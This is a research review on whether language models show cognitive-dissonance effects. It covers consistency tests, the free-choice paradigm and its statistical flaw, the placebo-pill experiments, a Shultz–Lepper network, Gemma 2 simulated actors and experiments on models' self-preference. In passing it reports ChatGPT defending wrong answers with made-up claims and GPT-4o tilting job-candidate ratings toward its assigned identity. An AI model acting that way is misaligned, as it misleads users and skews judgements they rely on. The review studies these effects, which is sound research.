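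The amount of contradiction may have mattered. The least popular description was the contradictory one about weights, which came from the original experiment, and the newly written ones may have been less contradictory. But the experimenter did not vary the number of contradictions within a description and reported no margins of error.

### Contradictions left in place

A drive for consistency should also make lasting contradictions uncommon. In 2024 Mondal and colleagues tested whether language models exhibit cognitive dissonance by comparing the models' stated answers with the beliefs revealed by their next-word probabilities. Such a mismatch is inconsistency rather than dissonance in Festinger's sense. If it persists without affecting the model's behaviour, it is evidence against a drive.

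Results from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model acts as though it had a particular belief about an unknown yes-or-no fact when a decision depends on that fact. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of such beliefs, especially in highly capable models. Because the paper studies actions rather than word probabilities, it does not show that the earlier mismatch has gone away.

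*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measures contradiction more simply, by asking models the same question several times. It uses questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse opposite answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that other researchers had trained further on narrow material to study a particular trait often contradicted themselves, including on questions about introspection and AI safety.

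The low rate in frontier models is not evidence of a drive, because a model that gives the same answer each time has no conflict to reduce. The high rate in the narrowly trained models is not strong evidence against a drive either, because a model in one conversation has no access to its answers in another. The high rate does show that training can leave a model with incompatible tendencies.

Variation between runs is also hard to interpret. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, the errors of frontier reasoning models become less systematic and more variable. They call this incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical definition differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection matters here because a model that makes a different mistake on each attempt need not hold conflicting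 positions within any one attempt.

Contradictions within one conversation are more informative, because both statements are in the context window. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which a model must secretly pick an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Researchers could look for a drive for consistency by continuing the game after two answers first contradict each other and recording whether the model corrects an answer, explains the conflict away or carries on. They would also need to measure how often models offer corrections and explanations in games where the answers are consistent.

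A model can also remove one inconsistency by creating another. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT defended wrong answers with false claims. These claims agreed with the answers but conflicted with what ChatGPT said when it saw the claims separately. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to keep an answer they see as their own, but keeping an answer is different from looking for a conflict and resolving it.

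The way developers train models may explain why so much inconsistency remains. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers usually specify and evaluate behaviour one output at a time, although many failures become visible only when one compares a model's responses to different inputs. They propose training models directly for consistency between responses. If that became common, it would be harder to find out what human language alone can produce, because the training objective would reward consistency.

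### Rate, choose, rate again

Another standard test for dissonance is the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Dissonance theory attributes this "spreading of alternatives" to the discomfort of giving up something attractive. The design looks easy to copy with a language model, but it has a flaw that went largely unnoticed for half a century.

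Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain the flaw, which Chen and Risen had described in 2010. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes an item, so a person may give two items the same rating but like one of them more. She will probably choose that one, and her next ratings will tend to reflect the difference that the first ones didn't.

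Suppose someone's true liking for album A is 5 and for album B is 6, and neither ever changes. Each time she rates an album, her answer is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. Her first ratings match if both are 5, because she rates A correctly and B too low, or if both are 6, because she rates A too high and B correctly. These two cases are equally likely, so when the first ratings match, each album's average first rating is 5.5.

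She then chooses B, because she likes it more. Her second ratings average 5 for A and 6 for B. The spread is

(6 − 5.5) − (5 − 5.5) = 1.

The ratings have moved apart by a full point, as dissonance theory predicts, although her preferences have not changed at all.

Researchers used to compare such hard choices with easy ones, between an item people liked and one they didn't, but this does not solve the problem. Izuma and Murayama simulated participants with fixed preferences and found a clear spread after hard choices but no noticeable spread after easy ones, because an easy choice reveals little that the ratings had not already shown.

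One remedy is to add a control condition in which people rate everything twice before they choose. Any spread in that condition cannot be due to the choice. In the example, the spread would again be 1 point, so if the usual order produced 1.3 points, only 0.3 could be an effect of choosing. Another remedy is to separate the choice from the preference. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but they had seen only nonsense letters. They later rated the destinations they believed they had chosen more highly, but not when a computer had made the choice. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with adequate controls and estimated the effect at d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the usual design.

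Ratings from a language model contain noise too, so an uncontrolled test would have the same flaw. Choices are easier to assign at random to a model than to a person. Researchers could put "I choose A" in the model's turn in half the conversations and "I choose B" in the other half, regardless of which it would have picked. They would have to swap the order of the items, in case the model favours the first, and either hide the earlier ratings or show the same ones in every condition, because a model may repeat a number it can see. Some conversations should say that another person, or a coin toss, had selected the item.

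With these controls, a larger shift after the model's own supposed choice would be a real effect of the text reporting that choice. The effect could still come from inference, since anyone who reads that a person chose album B will assume she likes it.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* includes a free-choice experiment in which Google's Gemma 2 played the participants. The simulated participants rated three products, such as wireless earbuds and a blender, from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all three again. The first ratings of the two options differed by at most one point in hard choices and by at least three points in easy choices. The table shows the average rise in the chosen product's rating.

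| | Hard choice | Easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 without added rules | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 with rules from Festinger's theory | 1.18 | 0.15 |

Without added rules, the rise of 0.20 is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. Comparing hard with easy choices cannot rule out the artefact, but there is hardly any effect here to explain. Also, only the prompt for hard choices described the participant as deliberating over a dilemma.

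The researchers built much of what a drive requires into the version with Festinger's rules. At each step, the system prompts the model to look for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. If the model finds an important one, the system records that the character feels discomfort, proposes three ways to resolve the conflict and selects one.

In one example from the peg-turning experiment, a character, Priya, accepts five dollars to tell the next participant that the dull task was fun. She could decide that five dollars is a fair price, think about how stressed the experimenter is, or exaggerate her enjoyment. The model chose the first option. Its prompt had included the statement that people usually rationalise what they have done rather than reverse it.

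The researchers adjusted the characters and scenes until they reproduced the human results. A language model can therefore follow the steps in Festinger's theory when it is given them. Without the rules, Gemma 2 shifted only slightly, which suggests that it did not follow those steps unprompted, at least in this setting. A larger or newer model might follow them unprompted.

### After the conversation ends

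The shift in GPT-4o's ratings ends with the conversation, because writing the essay does not change the model's weights. It is also unclear whether such shifts last in people. Sharot and colleagues measured preferences again three years after the choice. As a control, they also had the same participants make choices at that later date, after the second ratings. Izuma and Murayama doubt the comparison because three years separated the two sets of choices, and they note that Sharot and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the conditions at the later date.

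A system can preserve a model's shift by storing it as text. If a memory feature saved the sentence "The assistant thinks Putin is a good leader", that sentence would influence later conversations. Similarly, the system running the simulated characters adds each resolution to the character's memory as a thought, which later steps can use. This persistence depends on the stored text, so deleting the note would remove its influence. Researchers could find out what a note preserves by saving, for some conversations, only the fact that the model wrote the essay and, for others, only its later rating.

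Further training could make a shift last without a note, because it changes the weights. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models given negative and positive beliefs about themselves. When a user objected to its answer, Llama 3.1 changed it 19 to 23 percentage points more often with a negative belief about its own worth than with a positive one, depending on the training run. The difference was only about one point in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies whether training models on different accounts of what "I" refers to, such as the weights or a single running instance, changes their behaviour.

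In both cases, researchers chose what the model would learn about itself. To test whether a shift can become permanent, as Festinger's theory would suggest, they could train copies of one model on its own essay conversations. One copy would learn from conversations in which the model had a choice, another from conversations in which it followed orders, and a third from the same essays attributed to a user. The researchers would remove the ratings from the training text so that the copies couldn't just learn those numbers. They would then ask each copy about Putin in a new conversation. If the copy trained on essays the model chose to write had shifted its opinion most, the effect of choice would have outlasted the original conversation.

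## Whether emotion and a sense of self are needed

In Festinger's theory, people restore consistency to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. If he was right, a language model trained on human writing could reproduce the behavior this feeling causes without having the feeling. Some experiments suggest that even people can restore consistency without it. The GPT-4o essay experiment raises a similar question about the self, because the researchers argued that choice could affect the model only if something in it worked like a self.

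### Blaming the pill

To test whether discomfort causes attitude change, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people something else to blame the discomfort on. Their experiment, published as *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), had 77 participants.

As Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe it, the experimenter presents the study as research on a drug's effect on memory. Each participant tries to recall some nonsense words and then swallows a pill, which is a placebo. Depending on their group, participants read on the consent form that the pill will make them tense, relax them, or have no side effects. During a supposed 30-minute wait, the experimenter asks them to write a forceful essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campuses, and reminds half of them that they are under no obligation. Participants then rate how tense they feel and how much they support the ban, both on scales from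 1 to 31.

Participants who expected no side effects showed the usual choice effect. The effect almost vanished among those who expected the pill to make them tense, and it was larger than usual among those who expected it to relax them. The usual explanation is that choosing to write the essay made people uneasy. Those who blamed the pill for their unease had no reason to reconsider their opinion, while those who felt uneasy despite expecting to relax had more reason to blame the essay.

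Self-perception theory does not predict this result, because the pill changed neither what people wrote nor how free they were to refuse. An observer inferring a writer's opinion from the essay and the request would also have no use for information about the pill. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that feeling matters in people.

The tension ratings fit the explanation less well. Participants who expected the pill to relax them said they felt calm with or without a choice, yet those with one changed their attitudes most. Choice raised reported tension only among those who expected no side effects. The description of the pill may have affected how much tension people reported more than how much they felt.

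The experiment was also small, with about 13 people in each of its six conditions. The pill removed an effect of choice, but the replication in 39 laboratories, with thousands of students, did not find that effect. If the effect is unreliable, the evidence that the pill removes it is unreliable too.

Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves later gave some people a sedative and others an amphetamine, while telling everyone that the pill was a placebo. Among people who could refuse to write the essay, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. This is more direct evidence that bodily arousal plays a part, since it does not depend on what people say about their feelings. However, people who took the amphetamine and had little choice about writing the essay also moved towards its position, so arousal from a drug seems to have produced the attitude change that inconsistency is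 supposed to produce.

The arousal may not even have to be unpleasant. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* lists experiments in which people attributed their dissonance to pleasant things, such as cartoons or a comedy routine. People seem unlikely to mistake discomfort for the effect of a comedy routine. Findings like these led some psychologists to describe dissonance as neutral arousal that people interpret as good or bad afterwards.

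### Feeling worse, then better

In Festinger's theory, discomfort should fall once a person changes her attitude. Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine tested this in 1994 by varying when they asked writers about their feelings. Those who answered before they could report a changed attitude felt more uncomfortable than those who answered afterwards. A drive requires this rise and fall in discomfort, and nobody has yet shown it in a language model.

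Later work complicates the link between discomfort and attitude change. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018) asked 44 students to write in favour of looser rules on animal experiments, then asked what they had felt while writing. Students who reported more negative emotions were less favourable to the proposal (β = −0.38), and those who reported more positive emotions were more favourable (β = 0.30). β is the change in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion.

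The researchers had not measured attitudes beforehand, so they could not rule out that students who already supported animal research enjoyed the task more. In a second experiment, they measured attitudes and general mood several days before 106 students wrote in favour of cutting student aid by 20 per cent for every failed exam. They found the same relationships.

Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues explain the result by timing. A student who comes to agree with her essay has resolved the conflict and feels better about having written it, while one who still disagrees stays uncomfortable. Discomfort could therefore start the change and still end up lowest in the people who changed most. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the more uncomfortable students in the 39-laboratory replication were less favourable to higher fees. But it makes the theory harder to test, because if discomfort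 can go with either more or less attitude change, researchers can learn little about its role from a single measurement.

The replication also suggests that people notice a contradiction more than they are bothered by it. Buttlar and colleagues report that students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted (d > 0.58) and more uncomfortable (d > 0.22) than those who wrote the neutral essay.

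Experiments that change people's mood before the essay have had conflicting results. In one, electrodes on the face produced a frown, and participants changed their attitudes more than those in a neutral mood. *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* used film clips to create the mood and did not find that a bad mood strengthened the effect. The two methods may create different feelings, so neither result is strong evidence about how mood in general affects attitude change.

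In a later general model, Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues argue that dissonance reduction always begins with an emotional reaction, whether people then change their attitudes, play the matter down or deny responsibility. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that arousal can contribute to attitude change in people. Even if the stronger claim were true of people, it would not show that every system needs a feeling to become consistent, just as birds flapping their wings does not show that aircraft must.

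### Children, monkeys and amnesia

In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom tested whether making a choice changes the preferences of four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. They found three stickers that each child liked about equally, or three colours of sweet that each monkey liked about equally, and offered a choice between two of them. They then offered the rejected item alongside the third. Both children and monkeys tended to choose the third item, as though rejecting something had made them like it less.

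The flaw in free-choice experiments affects this one too. Suppose a monkey has a slight, fixed preference among the items A, B and C that the researchers could not detect, and that every order is equally likely. If it chooses A over B, only three orders remain:

A > B > C, A > C > B, C > A > B.

In two of the three rankings, the monkey prefers C to B, so it should choose C two-thirds of the time even if its preferences don't change.

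Egan and her colleagues tried to avoid this in 2010 with blind choices. The children and monkeys could not see what they were choosing, so their choices could not reveal an existing preference. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues cite two criticisms of the study in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014). The children's later preference was measured with another blind choice, which also cannot reveal a preference. The monkeys made ten open choices after the blind one, and according to the theory, each of those could have affected the next.

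If the animal results hold, language is not necessary for this kind of consistency, since a monkey can turn against a sweet it has rejected. The results don't show whether language is sufficient, so they leave open whether a system could acquire the tendency from text. They do affect what we would expect the text to contain. People may have had the tendency before they could write about it, and their writing would then carry traces of something that did not originate in language.

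Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues reported in 2001 that people with amnesia came to prefer the art prints they had chosen, about as much as other people did, although they could hardly remember choosing them. This suggests that the preference comes from an automatic process that needs neither reflection nor a memory of choosing. But the experiment was done before researchers began to control for the free-choice flaw.

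Salti and colleagues controlled for the flaw by comparing choices made before the second rating with choices made after it. Participants rated photographs of holiday destinations from 1 to 8 and chose between pairs they had rated about equally. Choosing before the second rating increased the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations by 0.25 points. The increase was 0.64 points in another group, who saw a reminder of their choice while rating each destination again. Without a reminder, choosing had a detectable effect only when people remembered the choice.

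A second experiment, with 36 people, found the same connection with memory. The researchers also made some choices harder to remember by following them with a demanding letter task. This lowered the share of choices people remembered from 44 to 32 per cent but did not significantly reduce the effect of choosing. Salti and colleagues therefore say they have only indirect evidence that memory plays a causal role. People may remember a choice better when they paid more attention to it, and attention could also affect their later ratings.

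A language model whose earlier words are still in its context window resembles the people who saw reminders. If the 2001 result is right, making a choice can also change the preferences of people with amnesia, even though they keep no memory of choosing. A model with fixed weights can't change in this way, so it could share at most the part of human consistency that relies on remembering.

### A network with no words or feelings

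In 1996, Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper showed that a very simple network can reproduce dissonance results. Each unit in the network stands for a cognition, and its activation shows how strongly the person holds it. Connections between units have positive weights where two cognitions fit together and negative weights where they clash. The network's consonance is

C = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of units, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The network repeatedly adjusts its activations in whichever direction raises C.

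A three-unit version with invented numbers shows how this works. The first unit stands for a student's attitude to higher fees, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and starts at −0.6. The second stands for her having written an essay in favour of them, and is fixed at 1. The third is 1 if she was ordered to write the essay and 0 if she was free to choose.

A favourable attitude fits the essay, so their weight is 0.2. An order also fits the essay, with a weight of 0.2. An order makes a favourable attitude less necessary as a reason for writing, so the weight between those two is −0.1. If the student was free, the only pair that contributes to C is her attitude and the essay:

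C = 0.2 × (−0.6) × 1 = −0.12.

Each other unit sends the attitude unit an input equal to its activation times the weight between them. Here the total input is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Suppose each step moves the attitude towards its maximum of 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the total input. The distance from −0.6 to 1 is 1.6, so the attitude rises by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, to −0.28. If the student was ordered, the total input is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the attitude rises by 0.16. The table also shows what happens if she was free but her attitude cannot change.

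| | Consonance before | What changes in one step | Consonance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | −0.120 | Attitude, from −0.60 to −0.28 | −0.056 |
| Ordered | 0.140 | Attitude, from −0.60 to −0.44 | 0.156 |
| Free, attitude fixed | −0.120 | "I was ordered", from 0 to 0.26 | −0.052 |

The network shows a choice effect, since the attitude moves twice as far when the student was free. When the attitude is fixed, the network raises consonance another way, by moving towards the false belief that she had no choice. People make this excuse too, and switching to another method when one is blocked is part of what a drive requires. (If the steps continued, the attitude would climb all the way to 1, so a realistic network also needs some cognitions to resist change.)

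Shultz and Lepper's networks reproduced results from the two main types of dissonance experiment, in which people either have too little justification for what they did or choose between similar options. The networks also predicted how people would re-evaluate two undesirable options after choosing between them, and a new experiment confirmed this. The confirmed prediction is better evidence than the reproductions, because researchers who choose the weights can usually match a result they already know. In the example above, the choice effect comes from the −0.1 included to represent it.

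The labels on the units help us interpret the network but don't affect the calculation. The calculation uses no language and contains nothing that represents discomfort, unless low consonance itself counts as discomfort. A system can therefore restore consistency, even in several ways, without feeling anything. GPT-4o may not work this way, however. It is trained to predict text rather than to raise a quantity like C, and nobody has shown that it calculates one.

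### What the simulated people needed

The simulated people in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* do use language, and they show how much a language model must be given before it behaves as the theories predict. The actor with Festinger's rules looks for conflicts of any kind, while the one with Aronson's looks only for conflicts that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent. Bem's actor asks what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do there, without looking for conflicts at all.

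In the peg-turning experiment, the actors received $5 or $200 for telling the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Actors in the control group told the next participant what they really thought. As before, one version had no added rules. The table shows the actors' average ratings of the task from −5 to +5, with 50 simulations in each condition. The people in the first row received $1 or $20 instead.

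| | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger's rules | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson's rules | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem's rules | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| No added rules | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

After lying, the version without rules rated the task 0.75 points higher than the control group for the small payment and 0.93 points higher for the large one. Both differences are at least four standard errors, so the researchers' statement that this version showed no attitude change in any experiment is not quite right. However, it did not respond to the size of the payment as people do. Carry-over alone would produce this pattern. The model's praise for the task raised its later rating, and the reason for the praise made little difference.

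Bem's actor came closest to the human pattern, although its rules mention neither conflict nor discomfort. This is only weak evidence for his theory, because the researchers had adjusted all three actors to match the known results.

The adjustments are more informative about the model's defaults. Early versions of the actors often didn't find the peg task boring and treated it as meditation or an exercise in concentration. The researchers had to add a memory of finding the task tedious, have the experimenter explain that it tested no skill, and restrict the actors to simple actions with the pegboard. Many actors also lied willingly because the experimenter seemed stressed and needed help. Wanting to help was reason enough to lie, so the payment hardly mattered until the researchers repeatedly told the actors how small or generous it was.

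In another simulated experiment, actors learned that they would have to eat a dead earthworm and waited alone with it for ten minutes. The experimenter then said that there had been a mistake and that they could measure the worm instead. In the original study, 80 per cent of people ate it anyway, apparently because they had talked themselves into it while they waited. The simulated actors ate it in 60 to 86 per cent of simulations when they had rules, most often with Bem's, and never when they had none.

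Self-affirmation, in which the actors wrote about a personal value, at first increased their attitude change instead of reducing it, because it reminded them of standards that the next task seemed to violate. The researchers solved this partly by choosing the values for the actors, such as helpfulness and respect for authority before the peg task. The same reversal happens with people, so tests of self-affirmation on a chatbot should vary the value and check whether it conflicts with the essay.

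Gemma 2's training text must have included many examples of people restoring consistency as the theories describe, yet the model needed all this help to do the same. This is evidence against the idea that training on language is enough to produce the pattern, but only for a small model playing invented characters.

### Whether a choice effect needs a self

The three-unit network is a counterexample to the argument that a choice effect implies a self, because it responds to choice even though none of its units represents a self.

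The network links an essay to an attitude because both belong to the same student, and an essay by someone else would need a much weaker connection. The connections therefore imply a self, but in this sense a self is little more than a record of which thoughts and acts belong together. A language model needs such a record for every speaker in a conversation.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) offers more direct evidence of a self. The researchers gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of very positive and very negative words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. An answer favoured the model if it paired the model's own name with a good word or a rival's name with a bad one. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves in 87 to 98 per cent of answers on average.

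When the researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4o's preference disappeared. The website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the programming interface does not. The researchers then added one line that identified the model either correctly or as a rival. The table shows how often the models favoured their real names, where 50 per cent means no preference.

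| | No identity given | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 89.5% | 11.8% |

So the preference mostly followed the identity that the models were given. It even transferred to Kingo, a fictional language model, and to the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. Mentioning a name did not by itself explain this, because telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" often made them favour the rival more.

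The identity GPT-4o was given also slightly affected its practical judgements. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that models have a core association between "self" and "good", which attaches to whatever identity they are given. They support this with a version of the test that used words like "me" and "not me" instead of names, in which both models paired "me" with good words even when given no identity. The researchers do not take this to mean that models are sentient or have a human sense of self, and APS's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* quotes them making the same point.

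People tend to write favorably about themselves, so a model could learn from text to associate "me" with positive words. If a line in the prompt then says that "you" are Kingo, the model needs only one more step to associate Kingo with positive words. This would be a kind of self-preference learned from language, but it need not involve anything that persists when the line is removed.

The researchers argue that the models were not just playing a role, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. But those instructions did not remove the identity, and a model may not classify a word game as a matter of bias. The persona selection account proposes that a chatbot's assistant is itself a character that training has selected. If so, playing a role and having an identity may be inseparable.

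Self-preference also differs from consistency, since someone can think highly of herself and still contradict herself often. Aronson's account connects the two, but it requires standards that conduct can violate. The identity line supplies no such standards, only a name that the model treats as good.

In the twelfth pilot for the essay experiment, the choice effect also appeared through the programming interface, which suggests that it does not depend on a name. If the researchers did not tell the model who it was, the effect persisted in conditions that removed the model's preference for its own name. The model might still have associated "me" with "good", so this does not rule out every kind of self. It does suggest that the self may differ between the two sets of experiments.

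Researchers could test the connection by running the essay experiment with the model given no identity, its true identity or a false one. If Aronson's account applied, choice should matter most when the model had an identity it regarded as good and the essay violated one of that identity's standards. Researchers could also change the identity between the essay and the rating. A smaller shift would show that the model treats the essay as someone else's, although an ordinary reader would also treat it that way if told that the speaker had changed.

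### Looking for feelings and a self inside the model

Ratings alone cannot show whether a model has an internal state that functions like discomfort, but researchers can look for one in the network's activity. Alec Radford's team found a unit in a network trained on product reviews that represented the feeling in a text and affected the network's output. But that unit responded to opinions about products, and a network that represents a reviewer's annoyance does not necessarily enter a similar state when it contradicts itself.

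Work on how models represent themselves is more relevant to consistency. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are less uncertain when they read their own text, which gives a model some basis for telling its own words from others'. In an experiment reported in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic placed an unrelated word in Claude's turn and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for that word to Claude's processing of the earlier text, Claude tended to accept the word as intended and could make up a reason for it.

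This suggests that a model's judgement about whether it meant to say something depends partly on its internal activity before the words appear, not only on whose turn they are in. A model might therefore treat a pasted essay as less its own if it would never have written that essay. However, Lindsey did not measure attitudes, and a model that explains a word it did not choose may only be continuing the conversation plausibly.

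Researchers could look for something like dissonance by first identifying internal patterns that appear when a model reads about people troubled by their own contradictions. They would then check whether such a pattern is stronger after the model freely writes against a firm opinion than after it does so under orders or writes for an opinion it holds. The pattern should weaken after the model revises its rating. It would also have to cause the revision, which researchers could test by suppressing the pattern before the model answers.

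Suppressing the pattern would be the closest counterpart to giving people a sedative. If the choice effect disappeared while the rest of the essay's influence remained, the pattern would be doing part of what Festinger attributed to discomfort, though we still wouldn't know whether the model felt anything. If the choice effect stayed the same, something other than that pattern would be producing it, and inference about the writer would remain the simpler explanation.
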